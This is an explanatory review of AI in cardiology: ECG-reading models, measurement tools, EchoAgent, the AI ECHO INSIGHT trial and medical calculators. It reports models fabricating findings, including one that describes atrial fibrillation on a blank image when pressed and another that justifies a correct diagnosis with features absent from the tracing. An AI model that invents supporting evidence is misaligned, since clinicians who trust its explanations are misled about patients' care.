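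A model can also give a correct answer without using the ECG. Liang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *ECG Mirage*, studied models that predict intensive care admission and deterioration from clinical information together with an ECG image. Their test swaps in another patient's ECG. If the prediction is just as good with the wrong ECG, the model can't have been relying on anything specific to the patient's own tracing. After Liang and colleagues trained the models to use the image, the wrong ECG cost about 16.5 percentage points of balanced accuracy for admission, but only 5.5 points for deterioration. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positive cases a model finds and the share of negative cases it clears.)

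A model's written explanation is a poor guide to whether it used the tracing. In one exchange in *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a model received a blank image and correctly replied that there was no ECG to assess. When pressed, it described a completely irregular rhythm with no P waves, the textbook description of atrial fibrillation. When pressed further, it responded that the image looked empty but still gave an answer.

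*How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* (Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2026) evaluates perception, or whether the features a model describes are present in the signal, separately from deduction, or whether those features support the diagnosis. A program checked each described feature against the raw voltages. Only 15% to 16% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's explanations passed, meaning that every feature they mentioned was present. The check is strict, since cardiologists' own notes passed only 67% of the time, but the notes still passed far more often than Gemini's explanations.

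In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly diagnosed a heart attack but justified the diagnosis with deep QS complexes, a typical sign of one, that did not appear in the tracing. Xu and colleagues suspect that such models pick the diagnosis first and fill in the evidence afterwards. Across the models and tasks, final accuracy correlated strongly with deduction (0.70) and only weakly with perception (0.18). A doctor who checks only whether an explanation makes medical sense would therefore miss most of these errors.

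### ECG language models

An ECG language model can take the recorded signal as input instead of a picture of it. A ten-second recording with twelve leads, sampled 500 times a second, contains 60,000 voltages, far too many to write out as text. *LEAP-LLM* (2026) describes one solution. An encoder, a network already trained on ECGs, divides each lead into 99 short stretches and turns each stretch into a list of numbers. A second component condenses these 1,188 lists into 111 tokens, the units in which a language model takes its input. Training on over a million pairs of instructions and responses about ECGs teaches that component and the language model to work together. Some models, such as the one in *ECG-R1* (2026), take both the waveform and an image drawn from it. The paper's tests include removing one of the two at random.

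Chung and colleagues, who built ECG-Agent, object that this kind of encoding often loses the fine detail needed to measure intervals. *ECG-LLM* (Selivanov, Jungmann and colleagues, 2026) partly supports this objection. Its model was trained on 679,112 ECG studies and answers from five seconds of signal, without tools. On 1,000 test ECGs, it did best on heart rate, QRS direction, and the widths of the P wave and QRS complex. It was middling on QTc and weaker on the PQ interval (also called the PR interval). Loss of detail can't fully explain the weaker results, because the model estimated the width of the small P wave well.

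Encoding the whole signal, unlike supplying a list of intervals, lets the model pick up patterns for which no standard measurement exists. Selivanov and colleagues tested their model on 5,442 ECGs from patients who had also had an echocardiogram. It found 75% of the patients with a thickened left ventricle, and 79% of those it flagged had one. It also found 78% of the patients with an ejection fraction of 45% or less, but only 42% of those it flagged for this had one. Its overall accuracy on ejection fraction was 77%, while answering "no" every time would have scored 82%. That might be acceptable for deciding who should have an echocardiogram first, but not for replacing the echocardiogram.

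ECG training also helps models that read images, though unevenly. Soubh and colleagues tested PULSE-7B, a small model trained on ECG images, on their ward tracings. Its balanced accuracy was 64.4%, or 69.2% with a shorter prompt, compared with 61.8% for ChatGPT-5. The advantage came mainly from identifying rhythm and extra beats. PULSE-7B did worse than the best general model on long QTc and ST changes.

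Models trained on signals can also lack medical knowledge. In the test by Xu and colleagues, OpenTSLM and QoQ-Med, two models that take in the waveform, scored highest for perception on rhythm and wave-shape questions, with 25% to 30% of their explanations fully supported by the signal. But in one patient, OpenTSLM correctly identified inverted T waves and failed to connect them with a thickened left ventricle. The case for using a tool is that a program could measure the signal well and a language model could interpret the measurements.

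The Munich model shares its name with a different system, described in *ECG-LLM* (Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff, 2025), which answers written questions about electrocardiography but does not read tracings.

### How a program measures an ECG

Measurement programs work through the signal in a fixed order. NeuroKit2, the open-source toolbox in both CardAIc-Agents and ECG-Agent, is typical.

NeuroKit2 first filters the ECG, because breathing makes the baseline drift slowly and mains electricity adds a fine ripple. With its default settings, it removes changes slower than half a cycle per second and then removes the ripple. It can't remove all the noise, because shivering muscles produce electrical activity at some of the same frequencies as the heart. Filtering out slow drift too aggressively can also distort the ST segment, which itself changes slowly.

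Next, NeuroKit2 finds the beats. The QRS complex is the steepest part of the tracing, so the program looks for the stretches where the voltage changes fastest and marks the highest point in each, called the R peak. The time from one R peak to the next gives the heart rate. If the program mistakes a tall, pointed T wave for a QRS complex, it counts an extra beat, and the error carries into every later step.

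The third step marks where each wave starts and ends. NeuroKit2 usually does this with a wavelet transform, a calculation that separates narrow features such as the QRS complex from broad ones such as the T wave. The end of the T wave is the hardest point to place because the wave fades into the baseline. Xu and colleagues warn that older rule-based methods often fail on ECGs from sick patients despite scoring well on those from healthy people. Wave detection was also the part of CardAIc-Agents that its two reviewing cardiologists rated poorly.

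The program then subtracts one mark from another to get each interval, and usually averages the result over several beats. Averaging reduces the effect of one bad beat but doesn't correct an error that recurs in every beat.

Fixed rules can turn some of these numbers into diagnoses. Deng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Failures Reveal What Metrics Miss*, write each rule as a condition, a measurement and a threshold. For example, the rule for first-degree heart block is a PR interval over 200 milliseconds. A language model writes the code for each rule once, and the code has to pass tests before use. The same ECG then always gives the same result, whereas the language models that Stelling and colleagues tested did not always give the same result for the same ECG.

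### A late T wave and a wrong recommendation

Small errors in marking waves can have large consequences. Suppose a patient takes the same two drugs as the man with chest pain, citalopram and clarithromycin, and her heart beats 100 times a minute. Her true QT interval is 360 milliseconds. The time between beats is 0.6 seconds, so Bazett's formula gives

QTc = 360 / √0.6 ≈ 465 ms

Now suppose the program marks the end of the T wave 40 milliseconds late, which is one small square on standard ECG paper. It measures a QT interval of 400 milliseconds instead of 360, and the formula gives 400 / √0.6, or about 516 milliseconds. Above 500, clinicians commonly consider the risk of a dangerous rhythm high enough to stop or replace a drug that lengthens the interval. At the correct value of 465, a sensible answer would be to check her potassium, review the drugs and repeat the ECG. At 516, a language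 model with accurate pharmacology will recommend stopping at least one drug at once, which is wrong advice even though the model copied the number and reasoned from it correctly.

The formula divides the measured interval, including any error, by the square root of the time between beats, so the error grows as the heart speeds up. A 40-millisecond error stays at 40 when the heart beats 60 times a minute, but grows to 52 at 100 beats and 57 at 120. People ill enough to need an ECG often have fast heart rates.

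The choice of formula matters too. Fridericia's correction, a common alternative, uses the cube root of the time between beats. It gives this patient a QTc of 427 milliseconds when the QT interval is measured correctly and 474 with the misplaced mark, so the same error would not take her over the threshold. A tool that returns only "QTc 516 ms" gives the model no way to notice this. Adding the raw QT interval, the heart rate and the name of the formula takes a few more words and lets the model or the doctor recalculate the QTc.

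A wrong heart rate can cause the same problem even when the QT interval is right. The best model in the test by Stelling and colleagues misjudged the rate by about 15 beats a minute on average. If a model read this patient's rate as 115, her QTc would be 498 milliseconds, and if it read 85, her QTc would be 428. A signal-processing program can easily count beats on a clean recording, so a tool should nearly always correct this error.

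### What classifiers get wrong

Many diagnoses depend on the shape of the waves across several leads and can't be made from any single interval. For these, developers train a classifier on thousands of labelled recordings. It takes in the voltages or an image and returns a probability for each label, which a preset threshold turns into a yes or a no. The classifier in ECG-Agent must also work with watches and patches that record only one lead, so it was trained with leads hidden at random to learn to use whichever remained.

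A classifier can only choose from the patterns it has learned, and some diseases look alike on an ECG. Deng and colleagues describe a patient with Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, in which an extra electrical pathway activates part of the heart too early. This distorts the QRS complex and the ST segment, and a classifier labelled the ECG as a heart attack. The same tracing had a short PR interval and a widened QRS complex with a slurred start, which all point to the correct diagnosis. A language model that received only the label "heart attack" would have had no reason to doubt it, but one that also received the PR interval might have.

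Classifiers also make more errors on recordings from another hospital. The four that Ahammad and colleagues trained on Chinese ECGs had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 on ECGs from the same source, but only 0.85 to 0.86 on PTB-XL, a public collection from elsewhere. Differences in equipment, patients and labelling could each explain part of the drop. The drop would probably be larger in practice, because the researchers drew both sets of images from digital signals in the same clean layout. They acknowledge that real scans have noise, compression and distortion. None of the studies discussed here added measured amounts of noise to the recordings, so it is unclear how quickly these classifiers get worse as the quality of the tracing falls.

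Even a very good classifier can lead a language model to change a right answer to a wrong one. Akar and colleagues also tested Queen of Hearts, a commercial neural network trained to detect blocked coronary arteries. It detected 23 of the 24 blockages, far more than the emergency specialists did, but raised false alarms in 4 of the 12 patients without one. Its overall accuracy was 86%, compared with 67% for ChatGPT 5.2.

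The study did not give ChatGPT the network's result, but its statistics are enough to work out what would have happened if ChatGPT had adopted it. The paper's paired tests depend on how often the two disagreed, and only one pattern of disagreement fits the published values. In that pattern, Queen of Hearts was right on all 12 ECGs that ChatGPT got wrong, and wrong on 5 of the 24 that ChatGPT got right. The correction rate would have been 100% and the reversal rate 21%. Four of the five reversals would have been false alarms, each of which could send a patient for an unnecessary invasive procedure.

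These rates come from patients who looked ill enough for doctors to send them for emergency imaging, and two thirds of them had a blocked artery. Blockages are much rarer among everyone who comes to an emergency department with chest pain, so there are fewer misses to correct and more right answers that a false alarm could spoil. But most of those patients' ECGs would look less alarming, so the network would probably raise false alarms for a smaller share of them.

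### ECG-Agent

Chung and colleagues built ECG-Agent, a conversational system, in four sizes, from one billion to 32 billion parameters, with the smaller ones meant to run on a phone. Its language models cannot read an ECG themselves, so they use a classifier, NeuroKit2 for measurements, and an explanation tool that marks the part of the recording behind a classification. The explanation tool handles only one lead at a time, so the twelve-lead version does not use it. On single-lead recordings, the tool's marks overlapped the correct stretch by 64% to 76%, depending on the abnormality.

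The researchers generated conversations about ECGs to train the agent. They wrote 20 sequences of actions, such as a question about the ECG, a call to the classifier, an answer and a goodbye. They combined these with seven topics and three levels of English, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a dialogue for each combination, based on real recordings from PTB-XL. This produced 21,837 dialogues, a tenth of which they kept for testing.

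The table gives accuracy scores on a scale from 1 to 5. The first three rows cover questions for which the agent called the classifier or the measurement tool. The other models answered the same questions without tools. PULSE and GEM are ECG language models, and GEM uses both the signal and an image.

| Type of question | Gemini 2.5 Flash | PULSE | GEM | ECG-Agent, four sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
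| Needs a tool, 12 leads | 1.85 | 2.27 | 2.48 | 3.44 to 3.54 |
| Needs a tool, lead I (watches) | 2.69 | 1.85 | 1.62 | 3.51 to 3.76 |
| Needs a tool, lead II (patches) | 2.52 | 1.88 | 1.64 | 3.63 to 3.88 |
| Needs no tool | 4.25 | 1.86 | 1.75 | 3.59 to 3.78 |

The agents scored well above Gemini on questions that depended on the recording, while Gemini scored higher on the others. The size of the agent made little difference, with the smallest scoring 3.44 on twelve-lead questions and the largest 3.54. This makes sense if the tools do most of the interpretation and the language model mainly reports their results. On single-lead recordings, Gemini's answers to the tool questions were less accurate than the agents' but often at least as complete.

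The agents were best at choosing the next action. They picked the expected one 89% to 95% of the time, compared with 67% to 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their answers agreed with the tool's output in 85% to 94% of cases. On twelve-lead recordings, the largest agent chose the expected action 94% of the time and agreed with the tool 89% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent and tool questions are no harder than the rest, about one in six of its answers would be wrong even if the tool made no mistakes.

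The design favors the agents in some respects. The test dialogues follow the same 20 sequences as the training dialogues, so an agent that has learned the sequences will often predict the next action correctly, whereas real patients change the subject and ask two things at once. The comparison models were not trained on these dialogues, which puts them at a disadvantage in style and format as well as in measurement. Chung and colleagues also did not test the same model with and without tools.

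The grading is also somewhat circular, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reference answers and then scored every model against them, though it worked from cardiologists' diagnostic codes and the measurements of another ECG program, Uni-G. An annotator who rescored 300 dialogues agreed with its scores fairly well on accuracy (a correlation of 0.70) and less well on completeness (0.46). A preference for its own family's style is unlikely to explain the agents' lead, because Gemini 2.5 Flash lost on every kind of tool question. A more serious weakness is that the reference intervals came from a program. If Uni-G and NeuroKit2 both marked the end of a T wave late, the agent would get full marks for a wrong measurement.

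The last row of the table shows that the agents averaged only about 3.7 even on questions that needed no tool. Much of the gap between 3.5 and a perfect 5 on the tool questions may therefore come from how these small models write and what they leave out, rather than from their tools.

### The same model with and without wave marking

Xu and colleagues tested a program with and without its tools, a comparison missing from ECG-Agent. The program checks explanations by having Claude Opus 4.5 write code to test whether a stated finding is present in the raw signal. Its most important tool is a neural network that marks the start and end of each wave. They ran the tests on about 900 ECGs with notes by cardiologists.

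Claude confirmed 83% of the findings in the notes with all its tools, 75% when the researchers removed only the wave-marking network, and 69% with no tools. It confirmed every finding in 67% of the notes with tools and in 46% without. The researchers then reversed key words in the notes, for example changing a wide QRS complex to a narrow one. Claude wrongly accepted 12% of these altered notes with tools and 14% without, so the tools did not make it more likely to accept false findings. Checking a note is easier than reading an ECG from scratch, because the note already lists what to look for.

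Physicians also reviewed a sample of cases where Claude disagreed with the cardiologist. They traced 63% of the disagreements to the wave-marking network, which had often made only a small error, such as measuring a QRS complex at 121 milliseconds when the limit is 120. In another 17%, the physicians all agreed that the code was right and the cardiologist's note was wrong.

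## Tools that measure the heart on ultrasound

Ultrasound measurements also have cut-offs, but each measurement takes more steps to produce. To calculate an ejection fraction from an ultrasound video, software has to recognise which part of the heart the video shows, find the edge of the left ventricle, turn the outline into a volume and compare two volumes. A language model often receives only the final number.

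### From video to conclusion

Suppose the 67-year-old man with chest pain becomes breathless and has an echocardiogram. His left ventricle holds 120 millilitres when full and 70 after it contracts.

| Step | Correct result | Error it can pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the view | Two views from the tip of the heart | A similar view passes for the right one, and the next program outlines the wrong shape |
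| Outline the ventricle | Its inner edge when fullest and emptiest | The line sits too far out, or the "emptiest" frame comes too early |
| Compute the volumes | 120 ml and 70 ml | The probe cut across the ventricle at an angle, so it looks too short |
| Compute the ejection fraction | 41.7% | A volume error becomes an error of several percentage points |
| Assign a grade | Mildly reduced | A small error becomes a different category |
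| Write the conclusion | Advice for that grade | The advice suits another patient |

The picture is flat, so the program has to estimate volume from outlines. The standard method uses two views at roughly right angles. The program cuts each outline into the same number of slices, usually 20, and treats each slice of the ventricle as an oval disk with one width from each view. If *L* is the ventricle's length, *n* the number of disks, and *a* and *b* the two widths of a disk, then

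volume = (π/4) × (*L*/*n*) × (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ)

Each disk's volume depends on its widths in the two views multiplied together, so an outline that is 2.5% too wide in both views makes the total volume about 5% too large. For a ventricle 40 millimetres across, 2.5% is half a millimetre on each side.

Now suppose the program makes that mistake only in the emptiest frame. It computes 73.5 millilitres instead of 70:

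- Correct: (120 − 70) / 120 = 41.7%
- With the error: (120 − 73.5) / 120 = 38.8%

The error moves the man below the 40% cutoff, into the category of heart failure with a reduced ejection fraction. If the program had overestimated both volumes by 5%, the errors would have cancelled out and the result would still be 41.7%. Errors are harmful when they affect one frame more than the other. They also matter more in weak hearts, because a 5% overestimate of the volume left after contraction lowers an ejection fraction of 60% by 2 points and one of 30% by 3.5.

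As with the misplaced T wave, a language model that reasons correctly from an ejection fraction of 38.8% will recommend treatment for the wrong category. Some drugs for that category may still help this man. The same error matters more near 35%, the guideline threshold for considering an implanted defibrillator, because it would turn a true 37% into about 34%.

Measuring programs draw an outline on the ultrasound image, so a cardiologist can see when it's in the wrong place. In an editorial quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *Research at ASE 2025* (2025), Timothy Poterucha and colleagues suggest that these programs may reduce automation bias, the habit of trusting a computer too readily, because doctors can "both see and believe" the measurement. A language model that gets the number without the outline can't check it this way.

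### How EchoAgent works

In *EchoAgent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that performs every step in the chain and has a procedure for handling doubtful measurements. Its base model is Qwen3-VL-Plus, a general model that accepts images and video.

Before it handles any patient, the system builds a knowledge base from a medical vocabulary and American and European guidelines on heart ultrasound. It splits these documents into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then sorts the passages into 14 groups, one for each part of the heart, such as the left ventricle or the mitral valve. For each part, it retrieves the most relevant passages and condenses them into a structured summary of how to view, measure and judge that part.

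The tools form three layers. In the first, a model called EchoPrime identifies the views. According to The Next Web's *EchoPrime*, it outperformed both specialised programs and earlier general ones on 23 cardiac benchmarks. The second layer outlines the chambers and the aorta. The third computes the ejection fraction, chamber sizes and right atrial pressure, and writes short reports on individual structures.

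For each question, the base model finds the relevant summary, breaks the task into steps and assigns a tool to each. Every tool returns a result with a confidence score. The model records these results in a graph that links each measurement to its source video and to the diagnoses it supports or contradicts. For example, an ejection fraction of 33.5% supports "considerably reduced" and contradicts "normal". The model then estimates how likely each diagnosis is, given all the evidence so far.

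If a step returns a low-confidence result, the model adds steps to the plan, such as measuring again from a different view. It continues until the evidence is consistent enough or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. Wang and colleagues don't specify how the tools calculate confidence or what score counts as low.

### What the tools added

Wang and colleagues tested the system on two public collections. CAMUS has two views of the left ventricle for each of 500 patients, and the team kept 100 patients for testing. The task on CAMUS was to grade the ejection fraction as normal (50% or more), mildly reduced (40% to 49%) or considerably reduced (under 40%). MIMIC-EchoQA has 622 multiple-choice questions about many parts of the heart, each with a video. The GPT-5 totals for MIMIC-EchoQA in the table combine its scores on the different parts of the heart.

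| System | CAMUS | MIMIC-EchoQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 30% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 with the tools | 68% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus alone | 35% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus with the knowledge base | 50% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus with the tools | 73% | 60.0% |
| EchoAgent, complete | 80% | 79.4% |

These results compare the same model with and without tools, and the gains are large. The tools must have corrected at least 38 of Qwen's 65 wrong answers on CAMUS and at least 102 of its 351 on MIMIC-EchoQA. The true numbers are higher if the tools also changed some right answers to wrong ones.

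The models had plenty of room to improve on CAMUS. The published scores imply that 40 of the 100 test patients had a normal ejection fraction, so a program that always answered "normal" would have scored higher than either model alone. GPT-5 alone identified none of the patients with a mildly reduced ejection fraction.

The three systems with the same tools scored 68%, 73% and 80% on CAMUS, even though a fixed rule converts the ejection fraction into a grade. Systems that received the same ejection fraction and applied the rule should have scored the same, so either they called the tools differently or they sometimes did not base the grade on the measurement. Running the tools in a fixed order and applying the cut-offs in ordinary code would have shown whether the language model made the grades more or less accurate.

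The scores also give a rough count of errors at the 40% line. GPT-5 with the tools found all 21 patients below the line but wrongly placed 11 others there. The complete EchoAgent seems to have found 18 of the 21 and wrongly included 5 others. EchoAgent's counts are less certain because two of its other scores don't correspond to any whole number of patients. So EchoAgent, though more accurate overall, probably missed three patients with weak hearts whom GPT-5 caught.

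On MIMIC-EchoQA, the knowledge base alone added 8 points and the tools alone added 16, but the complete system added 36. Wang and colleagues credit the way the system coordinates its parts, which is plausible because a valve measurement is of little use without the criteria for judging it. But the last step of the ablation adds both the knowledge base and the coordinating procedure to the tools, so the results don't show how much each contributed at that step. The third layer's written reports may also contain the answers to some questions. The results don't include a score for that layer alone, just as CardAIc-Agents doesn't include one for its "cardiology fellow".

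### Whether measuring again catches errors

The study doesn't show that re-measurement catches errors. No ablation removes only re-measurement, and the results don't include how often it ran or how the second measurement compared with the first.

The test data also limited what the system could re-measure. Each MIMIC-EchoQA question came with one video, so the system had no other view to measure from. CAMUS has two views per patient, but the disk method already uses both. The system could rerun a tool or compare the two views, but it had no third view to use. Re-measurement might be more useful on a hospital echocardiogram, which usually contains dozens of videos.

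Even with more videos, the procedure starts only when a tool reports low confidence. A tool can report high confidence in an outline that is half a millimetre too wide, or in a clear image that cuts across the ventricle at the wrong angle. A second measurement can also replace a good value with a worse one. A proper test would compare both measurements with a reference value for every patient, and count how many patients' values moved closer to the reference and how many moved further away.

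### The AI ECHO INSIGHT trial

Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system, ran the largest recent test of AI-written ultrasound reports, AI ECHO INSIGHT, on echocardiograms that its hospitals had already recorded. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI ECHO INSIGHT RCT for Automated Echo Reporting* lists a planned 1,200 patients, randomly assigned to three groups. An AI model drafted the report in one group, a sonographer (the technician who performs the scan) in another, and a cardiologist in the third. A different cardiologist, who was not told the source of the draft, then edited it into a final report.

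The main outcome was how often the final report differed substantially from the draft. A report counted if any key element changed substantially, according to the trial's registry entry as reproduced by Syfrah (2025). The key elements included the ejection fraction, the function of the right ventricle, chamber sizes, leaking or narrowed valves, and pressure in the right ventricle. The trial was designed to test whether the AI drafts were noninferior, meaning not worse than the human drafts by more than a margin set in advance.

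The investigators presented the results at the American Heart Association's meeting in November 2026. O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster* that cardiologists substantially changed 50.6% of the AI drafts and 49.7% of the human ones, which met the criterion for noninferiority. If the trial enrolled 1,200 patients in equal groups, the difference between those rates has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Buzby (2026) reports in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* that the cardiologists could not tell the AI drafts from the human ones.

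The human figure combines sonographers and cardiologists. Rigved Tadwalkar, a cardiologist outside the study whom O'Sullivan interviewed, pointed out that the AI drafts did about as well as the sonographers' but worse than the cardiologists'. The AI drafts were better on the heart's pumping function and weaker on pressures in the right side of the heart and on aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve between the heart and the aorta.

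The time saved also depends on what the AI draft replaces. Cardiologists took an average of 4.6 minutes to finish an AI draft, against 8.5 minutes to produce a report without AI. But at many hospitals, sonographers already write the drafts, and cardiologists took 282 seconds to finish one of those, compared with 274 for an AI draft. At those hospitals, the cardiologist saves eight seconds per report, so any larger saving would have to come from the sonographer's time.

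### Acting on a draft that no cardiologist has checked

If a language model acted on these drafts directly, about half the time it would be using a report that a cardiologist would substantially change. The 50.6% is not an error rate, because a one-grade change in how badly a valve leaks counts as substantial, and cardiologists often changed each other's drafts too. Some errors also go uncounted, because a cardiologist who has read a wrong draft may accept it. This affects human drafts as well, so the comparison between groups is still fair.

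An earlier trial gives a better idea of the risk for the ejection fraction alone. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI more effective than sonographer interpretation of cardiac function on echocardiograms* reports that cardiologists changed 16.8% of 1,740 AI estimates and 27.2% of 1,755 sonographer estimates by more than five percentage points. The 2.9-point error in the worked example would have fallen below that threshold, even though it moved the man into a different category of heart failure. A low rate of change is therefore much less reassuring for an ejection fraction of 41%, which is close to a category boundary, than for one of 60%.

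Some workflows already leave most readings unchecked. *Peer-Reviewed Study* (Hodson, 2026) describes a test by the company UltraSight in which students scanned 496 patients with a handheld device after four hours of training. Software read the scans, and doctors reviewed only the abnormal or unreadable ones, which came to 15.1%. The company reports that the combined process detected weak hearts well. Doctors can catch false alarms because they review every abnormal result, but nobody checks the scan if the software reads a weak heart as normal. The study didn't involve a language model, so it doesn't test whether one would misuse the readings.

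David Ouyang, one of the two lead investigators of the AI ECHO INSIGHT trial, doubts that even accurate measurements are enough on their own. In *Five claims about echocardiography AI that will be true by 2030* (Ouyang, 2026), he counts about 50 AI programs for heart ultrasound that US regulators have cleared, 30 of which only measure. He argues that relying on measurements would mislead clinicians, particularly about the right ventricle and leaking valves, because much of the interpretation is a matter of judgement. He has helped build models that write whole reports, so he is not neutral, but the trial's results on aortic stenosis partly support his caution.

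Doctors judge aortic stenosis partly by the pressure difference across the valve. A weak ventricle pushes less blood through, so the pressure difference can look moderate even when the narrowing is severe. A language model that received only "moderate stenosis" might advise waiting when the patient needs a new valve. If it also received the ejection fraction, the pressure difference and the valve area, it could detect the inconsistency and recommend another test.

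## Risk calculators and searches of the patient's record

A risk calculator is much simpler than a program that measures an ultrasound video. It applies a published formula or adds up points, which removes arithmetic errors. The language model still has to choose the right score and find the right inputs, often by searching the patient's record.

### A risk factor that appears only in the drug list

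Atrial fibrillation can cause clots in the heart, and a clot that reaches the brain causes a stroke. Anticoagulants lower the risk of stroke by reducing clotting, but they can also cause serious bleeding. The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline uses a points score called CHA2DS2-VA to help doctors decide who should take anticoagulants.

| Risk factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1 |
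| High blood pressure | 1 |
| Age 65 to 74 | 1 |
| Age 75 or over | 2 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Earlier stroke, mini-stroke or clot that blocked an artery | 2 |
| Vascular disease, such as an earlier heart attack | 1 |

The guideline recommends an anticoagulant at 2 points or more, and advises doctors to consider one at 1 point.

Suppose a 66-year-old man has atrial fibrillation and no other diagnosis in his notes. His drug list includes amlodipine and indapamide, which doctors prescribe mainly for high blood pressure. He gets 1 point for his age and 1 for high blood pressure, which counts even if the drugs have brought his readings back to normal. His score is 2, so the guideline recommends an anticoagulant. If the model reads only his diagnoses, it enters "no" for high blood pressure. The calculator correctly returns 1 for those inputs, and the guideline then recommends only considering an anticoagulant.

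A model can also easily make the opposite error and count high blood pressure that a patient doesn't have. Many people with atrial fibrillation take metoprolol to slow the heart, and metoprolol also lowers blood pressure. A model that treated every drug that lowers blood pressure as proof of high blood pressure would give some 66-year-old men 2 points instead of 1. A doctor could catch either mistake if the answer listed each input with its source, for example "high blood pressure: yes, inferred from amlodipine and indapamide".

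*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of a missed drug. A 47-year-old man in an emergency department had diabetes, high blood pressure and a prescription for atorvastatin, which lowers cholesterol. The model recorded no high cholesterol, so the calculator counted two risk factors instead of three and returned a HEART score of 4 instead of 5. Doctors usually treat scores of 4 to 6 as one risk group, so this error would probably not have changed his care. But the same kind of error changes the advice for the man with atrial fibrillation, because his score is at a threshold.

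### Old scores with new thresholds

The previous European guideline used CHA2DS2-VASc, which has the same risk factors but adds a point for women. Its thresholds for women were one point higher, at 2 for considering an anticoagulant and 3 for recommending one. The man in the example scores 2 on both versions. For women, both versions lead to the same advice when each score is used with its own thresholds, but using one version's score with the other's thresholds can change the advice.

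| Woman aged 66 | New score and thresholds | Old score and thresholds | A possible mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other risk factor | 1, consider | 2, consider | Old score, new thresholds: 2, recommend |
| High blood pressure | 2, recommend | 3, recommend | New score, old thresholds: 2, consider |

A model can easily mix versions of a risk score, because much of its training text is older than the 2024 guideline. *CardioAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches European guidelines but has CHA2DS2-VASc among its calculators. If a search returned the 2024 thresholds, the model would have the score from one version and the threshold from the other. A calculator could prevent this by returning the version name and matching advice with the score.

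Other scores have the same problem. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, lists conflicts between versions as one of the three main causes of error when models calculate from memory. The examples include two versions of a liver score and two of a kidney function equation.

### Models with and without calculators

Most research on this question uses *MedCalc-Bench* (2024), a test in which a model calculates a particular score or value from a patient's note. It separates errors in the formula, in the inputs taken from the note, and in the arithmetic. When an answer contains several errors, only the earliest counts, so a misread note isn't counted if the formula is also wrong.

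When a model works from memory, formula errors are its most common mistakes. When Krohn-Grimberghe added the formula to each question, the mid-range model GLM-4.6V scored 81.5%, up from 51.9%. The model could run Python code both with and without the formula, so it may have used code for some of the arithmetic.

GPT-5.2, with search and code, then correctly answered 140 of the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong in its best run. Krohn-Grimberghe concludes GPT-5.2 would score about 95% on the whole test. That estimate assumes GPT-5.2 would also correctly answer every question GLM-4.6V got right, but it wasn't tested on those questions.

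Zhong and colleagues ran the clearest comparison with and without calculators, on 1,100 questions from a corrected version of the test. GPT-5.5 wrote a program for each of the 55 calculators. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model they had fine-tuned for the task, read each note and filled in the inputs.

| System | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, no calculator | 69.5% |
| With calculators that GPT-5.5 wrote from memory | 73.3% |
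| With calculators that GPT-5.5 wrote from published rules, then tested and repaired | 86.7% |
| The same repaired calculators with perfect inputs | 94.9% |

The repaired calculators must have corrected at least 190 of the 336 answers that were wrong without them (57%). The totals don't show how many right answers became wrong. The calculators written from memory added less than 4 points, so most of the gain came from getting the rules right rather than from running code.

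Even the repaired calculators contained mistakes. One that converts doses between steroid drugs first checks whether the drug's name contains "cortisone". Because "hydrocortisone" contains that word, the program treated it as cortisone, a different drug, and returned 4.89 milligrams instead of 6.03. GPT-5.5 had tested each program on only eight randomly chosen examples. In *AgentMD*, a language model built more than 2,000 calculators from research abstracts, and a sample of 100 passed 91.6% of their tests. A hospital that lets a model write its calculators therefore needs to check each one against the published rules, especially at the boundaries between categories.

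Zhong and colleagues attribute 80 of their best system's 146 remaining wrong answers to the inputs and 66 to the calculators. The figure of 66 looks slightly too high, because the calculators failed on only 56 questions when given perfect inputs. So at least ten of the 66 probably involved an input that counted as correct but was in a form the calculator handled badly, such as a different unit.

The model filled in 97.5% of the individual inputs correctly, but the calculators need an average of about six inputs. If errors were independent, all six would be right only about 86% of the time (0.975⁶). Input errors were especially common in the HEART score and other calculators that depend on symptoms, timing and medical history.

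Calculators also helped in other tests. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, Goodell and colleagues (2025) found that calculators built for each task cut wrong answers from 88% to 16% for an agent based on a Llama model, and from 64% to 4.8% for one based on a GPT model. The calculators therefore corrected at least 82% and 92% of the wrong answers, respectively. Those models started with far more wrong answers than current ones do, so they had more room to improve.

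The evidence specific to cardiology is much weaker. *CardioAgent* tests GPT-4o-mini on nine invented heart cases, with and without a combination of calculators, patient records and guideline search. Five answers improved with the tools, and the other four stayed the same. But the reference answers came partly from the rules built into the tools, and the scoring counted expected keywords.

### When the answer key is wrong

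Language models helped to write the original answers to *MedCalc-Bench*. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each answer without seeing the original. They estimate that at least 27% of the original answers were wrong or impossible to calculate from the patient's note.

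Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed answers themselves. They agreed with the new answers in 37 cases and with the original ones in 10. Krohn-Grimberghe separately found more than 20 errors in the test's calculators. One error, a misspelling of "liver disease", removed the points for that condition from every patient who had it.

Ye and colleagues found that the original answer key understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points. Errors in the key can also distort a comparison with and without tools. If a calculator moves a model from the key's wrong answer to the true one, the test counts the correction as a new error. Results from the original and corrected versions of the test are therefore hard to compare.

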